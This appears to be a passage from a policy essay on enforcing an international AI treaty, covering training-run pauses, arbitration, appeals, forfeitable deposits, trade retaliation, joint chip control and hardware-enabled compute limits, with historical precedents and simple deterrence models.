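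Automatic deadlines suit a pause better than a confiscation, because an innocent developer can resume its work after a pause. But if 20,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, pausing them costs almost $1 million a day, and a rival might make an accusation just to impose that cost. Waiting six days would also be too slow to stop the three-day run in the earlier example, so the agency would need the power to order an immediate pause when its own monitoring showed a very large run under way.

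National courts could help enforce a treaty panel's findings. Under the 1993 side agreements to the North American Free Trade Agreement, on labour and the environment, a state that won a case against Canada could register the panel's decision with Canada's Federal Court, where it became a court order. Dorn and Scott write that Canada asked for this procedure and that it applied only to Canada. The United States and Mexico faced penalty tariffs instead. No dispute got as far as enforcement, so the procedure is untested. In an AI treaty it could be powerful, because a court can order a company to stop training even when the government would rather not act. The United States would probably resist giving a foreign panel that much influence over its courts.

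### Disputes between the United States and China

Voting rules work badly in the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose. If a finding needs both votes, the accused can block it, but if the accused may not vote, the accuser decides alone. The accuser also decides if penalties take effect unless the council votes to stop them, because it can refuse to vote against the penalty. Under that rule, if each government accused the other, both penalties would stand.

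Outside arbitrators would give both governments a better chance of a correct decision. Suppose each arbitrator judges correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, while an accuser always votes for a finding and an accused state always votes against one:

| Who decides | Chance of a finding if guilty | Chance of a finding if innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments must agree | 0% | 0% |
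| The accuser alone | 100% | 100% |
| One neutral arbitrator | 80% | 20% |
| A majority of five neutral arbitrators | 94% | 6% |

Adding arbitrators would help less if they all relied on the same faulty satellite analysis, because five would then be little better than one.

In 1872, five arbitrators decided a dispute between Britain and the United States over warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain and the United States each named one arbitrator, and Italy, Switzerland and Brazil named the others. The British arbitrator dissented, but Britain paid the $15.5 million award.

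More recent cases are less encouraging. In 1986 the United States lost a case at the International Court of Justice over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China refused to take part in the arbitration the Philippines brought over the South China Sea and rejected the ruling in 2016.

In nuclear safeguards agreements, governments have usually accepted binding arbitration for most disputes but not for the most serious one. Dorn and Scott note that either side may take a dispute under the standard agreement to binding arbitration without the other's consent. If one side fails to name an arbitrator within 30 days, the president of the International Court of Justice can do it, so neither side can block the case by refusing to appoint one. But the agreement excludes disputes over a finding by the IAEA Board that it cannot rule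 out the diversion of nuclear material.

The main alternative is a larger council. If the United States and China shared a seven-member council with five other states, and neither could vote in a dispute between them, three of the other five could decide. Those five governments would have a better claim than private experts to approve a penalty, but some would depend on American protection or Chinese trade. As founders, the United States and China could keep their power to change the rules quickly, while arbitrators decided the facts of any accusation and the larger council set the penalty. Both governments would be more likely to agree to this if the penalties were modest and the arbitrators could not order the use of force.

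### Protecting an innocent state

All these rules make penalties more likely, so they also make mistaken accusations more harmful. An accused state needs to know the evidence against it, but governments often keep that evidence secret, as the United States did with its intelligence on Russia's forbidden missile. In some British national security cases, a lawyer with a security clearance sees the secret evidence and argues for the accused, but generally may not discuss it with them afterwards. Arbitrators could use a similar arrangement, though few intelligence services would show their best material to a foreigner. A reasonable compromise would allow secret evidence to justify an inspection but not a penalty.

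The treaty must also specify how strong the evidence has to be. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. It predicts the same problem with AI, where reducing the uncertainty may mean exposing more secrets.

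In the earlier example, a detection system that checked 1,000 sites flagged eight of the ten guilty ones and about 50 innocent ones. If the agency runs a second, independent check with the same error rates on the flagged sites, it flags about six guilty sites and two or three innocent ones. A third check leaves about five guilty sites and almost no innocent ones, but by then about half of the violators have escaped. The treaty could therefore require more proof for more serious consequences, with one flag enough for an inspection, two for a pause and three for taking chips.

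A government that cannot test an AI model or analyse power records can make little use of the right to reply. Since 2001, a centre in Geneva has given developing countries low-cost legal help in WTO cases. An AI agency could similarly fund independent specialists, and could give a state more than five days to answer after its chips have stopped running.

Appeals can strengthen deterrence because states have more reason to comply when compliance protects them from penalties. With the earlier figures (p = 0.8, q = 0.9, S = 100 and a false detection rate of e = 0.2), a violator expects to lose 72 and an innocent state 18, so the treaty deters violations that gain less than the difference, 54. If an appeals body clears and fully compensates three quarters of the innocent states, their expected loss drops to 4.5 and the treaty deters violations that gain less than 67.5. Even if the body also wrongly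 cleared one violator in ten, that threshold would still be about 60.

The book's treaty provides for neither appeals against findings nor compensation. Appeals should not delay a pause, since a dangerous training run could finish in the meantime, but they should come before any irreversible step. Compensation can replace confiscated chips or lost rental income, but not people killed in a strike. Fiji could not force the United States to pay for a false accusation, so the money should come from a fund that all parties have paid into beforehand.

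## Penalties that would cost a powerful state something

A powerful state can refuse an order to hand over chips or pay a fine. Other parties have a better chance of imposing a penalty that doesn't require the violator's cooperation, either by doing something the treaty normally forbids or by withholding something they already hold that the violator wants. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks perfect verification is impossible. He describes a more modest aim of making cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that complying is rational even without trust.

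### Suspending part of a limit

When one party breaks a limit, a treaty could let the others exceed theirs by a set amount for a set time. The rest of the treaty would still bind every party, including the violator. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty, by contrast, freed Russia to build the missiles it wanted.

The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons but let its members build larger ones if another country did. Japan had refused to join, and in 1938 it would not say what it was building, so Britain, France and the United States raised the limit to 45,000 tons while keeping most of their other limits. Japan went on building the *Yamato*, which exceeded even the new limit.

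Like any restorative measure, suspending obligations to a violator is too weak if it only cancels the violator's advantage. The freedom the other parties gain has to harm the violator more than the violation helped it.

The same suspension would also affect strong and weak states differently. Suppose the United States and China may each use 100 units of computing power for training, and a violation by one lets the other use 120 for a year. The United States could probably use all 20 extra units, but China, which is short of chips, might manage only five. If the harm to the violator is proportional to the extra computing power the other state uses, a Chinese violation would harm China four times as much as the same American violation would harm the United States. A country with no large clusters could not use the extra allowance at all.

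If the injured party responds with extra training of its own, it may also create the danger that the treaty exists to prevent, and states that kept their promises would share the risk. It could instead withhold data about its own forces or expand its ordinary AI services, while keeping to the cap on large training runs. These responses would be safer but would hurt the violator less.

### Trade retaliation and Antigua's case

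A tribunal could authorise the injured party to restrict trade with the violator, as the WTO does. Antigua and Barbuda's dispute with the United States over online gambling shows how little this can do for a small country. Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth $3.4 billion a year. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) objected that this was nearly four times Antigua's economy and put the harm at no more than $500,000 a year. The arbitrators settled on $21 million.

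Antigua depends on imports and American tourists, and it argued that ordinary sanctions would barely affect the United States but would greatly harm Antigua itself, as ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* explains. In January 2013 the WTO's members let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead, but it had still not done so by June 2014, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014).

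Antigua preferred a settlement. By 2017 it said it was owed about $200 million and had been offered about $2 million, according to New's *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (2017). A year later its ambassador put the losses at $315 million, which is fifteen years of losses at the arbitrators' annual rate. The American ambassador called Antigua's demands "extreme" and said that WTO rules did not provide for monetary payments, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). He had a point, since the ruling allowed retaliation and did not order compensation. The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026, according to Wilkinson's *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (2026).

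$21 million a year is more than $200 per Antiguan and about six cents per American. Under the WTO's limit on retaliation, the penalty depends on the accuser's size rather than the violator's gain. An AI treaty with this rule would let a great power break its promises to small countries with little penalty. The treaty's tribunal should base the amount on the violator's gain.

Several parties could also retaliate together. Developing countries have proposed this at the WTO, and in 2002 Mexico suggested letting a state that could not use its right to retaliate transfer that right to another state. Members adopted neither idea. In late 2023 China, India, South Africa and others called for Antigua's case to be settled, according to Antigua.news (2023), but they had no right to retaliate on its behalf.

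Joint retaliation would cost a great power much more than retaliation by a single state, but the states taking part would pay more for imports and might face retaliation themselves. A large economy could still undermine the tribunal by blocking the appointment of its judges. On 25 September 2026, the United States blocked the selection of WTO appeal judges for the 100th time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

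### Deposits that a violator would forfeit

Each party could deposit money or computing capacity with an outside holder when it joined, and lose the deposit if a panel found that it had violated the treaty. The holder would then not have to collect the penalty from the violator. The European Union has collected a fine in a similar way. In June 2024 its highest court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for breaking asylum rules. Hungary refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds that Hungary was due to receive.

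Adversaries have used a deposit too. Under the 1981 agreement that freed American hostages in Tehran, Iran left $1 billion in an account in the Netherlands to pay successful American claimants. It had to refill the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. American claimants eventually received more than $2 billion, although Iran stopped refilling the account in the 1990s. The United States made no deposit to cover claims against itself.

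With the earlier figures (G = 30, p = 0.8 and q = 0.9), the condition for deterrence gives the size of the deposit, D:

D > 30 / (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 41.7

If a compliant state has a 2 per cent chance of a false finding, and forfeiture follows a false finding as often as a true one, its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.9 × 41.7, or about 0.75. The deposit has to rise slightly, to about 42.7, because complying no longer guarantees that a state keeps its money. If the 2 per cent chance applies every year, an innocent state has about a one in three chance of at least one false finding in twenty years, so it would need a way to appeal and get its deposit back.

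If each unit in this example were worth $1 billion, the deposit would be about $42 billion. The United States could borrow that much without much difficulty, but it is more than ten times Antigua's annual output. The holder could invest the deposit and pay the interest to the state that made it, so a compliant state would lose little.

The deposits would also need a holder that can resist pressure. Dollar payments normally pass through American banks, and the American government could order those banks to block a transfer of its own deposit. Gold or a mixture of currencies held in a neutral country would be safer. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, which showed that a great power can lose access to money it keeps abroad and gave other governments a reason to keep less there. Forfeited deposits could go into the fund that compensates innocent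 states. They should not go to the accuser, which would then profit from false accusations.

A party could instead deposit chips in a data centre in another country and use them remotely until it was found to have broken the treaty. At 2025 prices, $42 billion would buy about 1.3 million H100s. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is roughly two thirds of China's computing power but only about a tenth of America's. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so the parties would have to top up the deposit regularly. A host country might also be tempted to keep the chips.

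This calculation fails when nobody can reverse the gain or put a price on it. A government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance might value it at 10,000 instead of 30. The deposit would then have to be nearly 14,000, more than any state would plausibly put up. A government that thought its survival depended on winning the race might not be deterred by a deposit of any size. If it won, it could use its new power to threaten the holder of the deposit, and the chance of forfeiture would fall towards zero just when the penalty was due.

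Forfeiture also comes too late to undo such a violation. Once the deposit is gone, the state has no financial reason to delete the model. Deposits therefore work better for violations that others can correct, such as blocking inspectors or hiding a cluster that has not yet completed a dangerous run. The treaty has to stop the training to prevent a model that might be superintelligent.

### Joint control of chips and cloud services

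Controlling the supply of chips can penalise a violation and make the next one harder. Under joint control, makers of chips and chipmaking machines in every participating country would need approval from a shared body to deliver their products. A finding that a state had broken the treaty would stop deliveries to that state.

In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together under shared control. A committee of the three governments oversees the project and must agree on major questions. The arrangement has lasted more than half a century, but all three countries are allies. It also failed to stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, from taking the project's centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor.

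Cutting off the supply of chips would hurt the United States less than it would hurt a small country. If the United States got no new chips for a year while everyone else's computing power kept growing at the recent world rate, it would still have about 44 per cent of the world's total. The US government could also order chip factories on American soil to keep delivering.

A joint body could also tell data centres outside the violator's territory to stop serving it, which would work as quickly as the order on Fable 5 did. If the United States were the violator, it would lose the use of the data centres its companies run abroad but keep those at home. A small state that rents all its computing power could lose all of it, so the rules would need exemptions for essential services.

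Suppliers might also use their control over supply as leverage in unrelated disputes. To partly address this problem in the nuclear field, the IAEA has kept a reserve of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019 for members in good standing whose normal supply fails. An AI treaty could create a similar reserve of computing capacity for compliant states. Negotiators would still have to persuade the United States to share a power it can now use alone, which may be the hardest part of the scheme.

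### Limits built into the hardware

Engineers could build a limit into every party's chips, making it difficult for even a great power to break. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose pairing each AI chip with a second processor that monitors its use, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Anyone could inspect the design, and the parties could update its rules. A government could then prove that it was respecting a training limit without revealing what it was training.

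A simpler idea is a digital licence for chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists licences that work offline among the tools for pausing AI development, along with caps on the FLOP a chip may perform. If a licence lasted 90 days, say, the parties could penalise a violator by not renewing it. Like snapback, this reverses the usual default, because the violator cannot keep using its chips unless the other parties act.

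Licences would bind the United States only if no American company or agency could issue them alone. For example, a chip could require approval from three of five keyholders in different countries. Britain and the United States used physical keys in a similar way from 1959 to 1963, when launching a Thor nuclear missile from a British base required one key held by a British officer and another held by an American.

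Much of this is still research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most of the methods they examined would need years of development, but that inspectors could begin with simple ones immediately. Later work does not change that picture much:

| Tool | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Inspectors count chips, install cameras and question staff | Usable now, if governments give access |
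| Slower links between groups of chips | Each group can answer users' requests but cannot join a large training run efficiently | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
| Remote location checks | A chip's response times show roughly where it is | Needs better protection against forged signals |
| Monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure | It checks how the chip is used and may disable it after tampering | Research and early design |
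| Licences under shared control | Chips stop unless several parties approve | Research |

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the monitoring processor in under two years, then add it to existing chips. In September 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues still counted hardware changes among the tools least ready for use. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly backed research programme, another sign that the technology is immature. A companion study to the work of Petrie and his co-authors, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a choice between stronger security and faster deployment. Apparently nobody has publicly shown a design that would withstand a government that had the chips in its own laboratories.

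A treaty does not have to wait for these devices. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors with broad access could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. But inspectors only detect violations. If a government expelled them, only the hardware could prevent a violation.

Hardware limits would burden the United States the most in absolute terms, because it would have to modify millions of chips and let foreigners help decide whether they run. A country that rents its computing power would give up less, since it already depends on others' decisions. The limits could still favour powerful states, because a state with its own chip factories could secretly make chips without the limits. A licensing system would also attract hackers, who could use it to shut down banks and hospitals in many countries at once.

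### Penalties that keep states from joining

A penalty heavy enough to deter cheating may also keep states out of the treaty or drive them to leave. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that exceeded its emissions limit in 2008–2012 had to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period. Canada was far above its limit and announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw. Its environment minister said withdrawing would save about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal was lawful, and Canada faced no penalty.

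A simple model shows how much room there is between a penalty that is too light and one that is too heavy. Let B be what a compliant state gains by joining, after its costs and compared with staying outside. It joins only if B is greater than its expected loss from false accusations, e × q × S. Combined with the earlier condition for deterrence, this gives

G / ((p − e) × q) < S < B / (e × q)

With the figures from the deposit example, the penalty S must be above about 42.7 to deter cheating. A small state that gained B = 5 from access to chips would accept a penalty as high as 278. A great power with its own chips might gain only B = 0.5, and would accept no more than about 28. A penalty large enough to deter it from cheating would then keep it from joining.

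More accurate detection helps with both problems. If 20 per cent of innocent states were falsely accused, B would have to be at least 10 for any penalty to work, compared with at least 0.77 if 2 per cent were.

Three of the model's assumptions may not hold. The first is that a loss of 43 is exactly 43 times as bad as a loss of 1, though a government might find one large, public penalty much worse than that. The second is that the rate of false findings is fixed, though a state with powerful enemies may expect them to influence the panel. The third is that a state thinking of joining has no wish to cheat later. A government that wanted to keep that option would dislike heavy penalties even if every finding were correct.

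B, the value of membership, also depends on who else joins. It probably jumps once both the United States and China have joined, rather than rising steadily with the share of the world's computing power under inspection, because neither country gains much security until the other is in. American restraint is also worth much less to China if the United States can leave whenever it likes.

Negotiators can make states more willing to accept heavier penalties by making membership more attractive, for instance with shared computing power, or by making staying out less attractive. Export bans on chips put pressure on small states outside the treaty but give the United States little reason to join. The parties could also start with small deposits and increase them as inspectors proved reliable. To prevent an exit like Canada's, the holder should keep a departing state's deposit until inspectors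 had settled any accusations about its time as a member.

### Equal amounts or equal burdens

Treating states alike could mean taking the same amount from each or the same share of what each has. For a deposit of chips, these two rules give very different results. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, which imply about 14 million H100 equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China, and adds a hypothetical small state with 2,000.

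| Rule | United States | China | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of chips from each | 1.3 million, about 10 per cent of its total | 1.3 million, about 65 per cent | Impossible |
| A tenth of each state's chips | 1.4 million | 200,000 | 200 |

Penalties scaled to a state's ability to pay fit symmetric enforcement better than identical fines, because symmetric enforcement requires the same violation to bring a comparable burden. Governments already accept this kind of scaling for the UN's regular budget, of which the United States pays 22 per cent, China about 20 per cent, and the poorest members as little as 0.001 per cent.

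But scaling can make a penalty too light for a small state. A banned model might be worth nearly as much to a small state as to a large one, and losing 200 chips, worth about $6 million, would hardly deter it. The treaty could therefore set a minimum penalty above the likely gain from each kind of violation. A small state that could not deposit that much could instead agree to forfeit future chip supplies if it broke the treaty. This minimum would be harder on poor states, so it should apply only to violations serious enough to need it.

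The parties would also have to agree on how to measure capacity. If they counted only declared chips, a state could reduce its deposit by hiding some. National income is harder to hide but is a weaker measure of AI capacity. The United States would probably object to depositing seven times as many chips as China, even though each would be risking the same share of its computing power.
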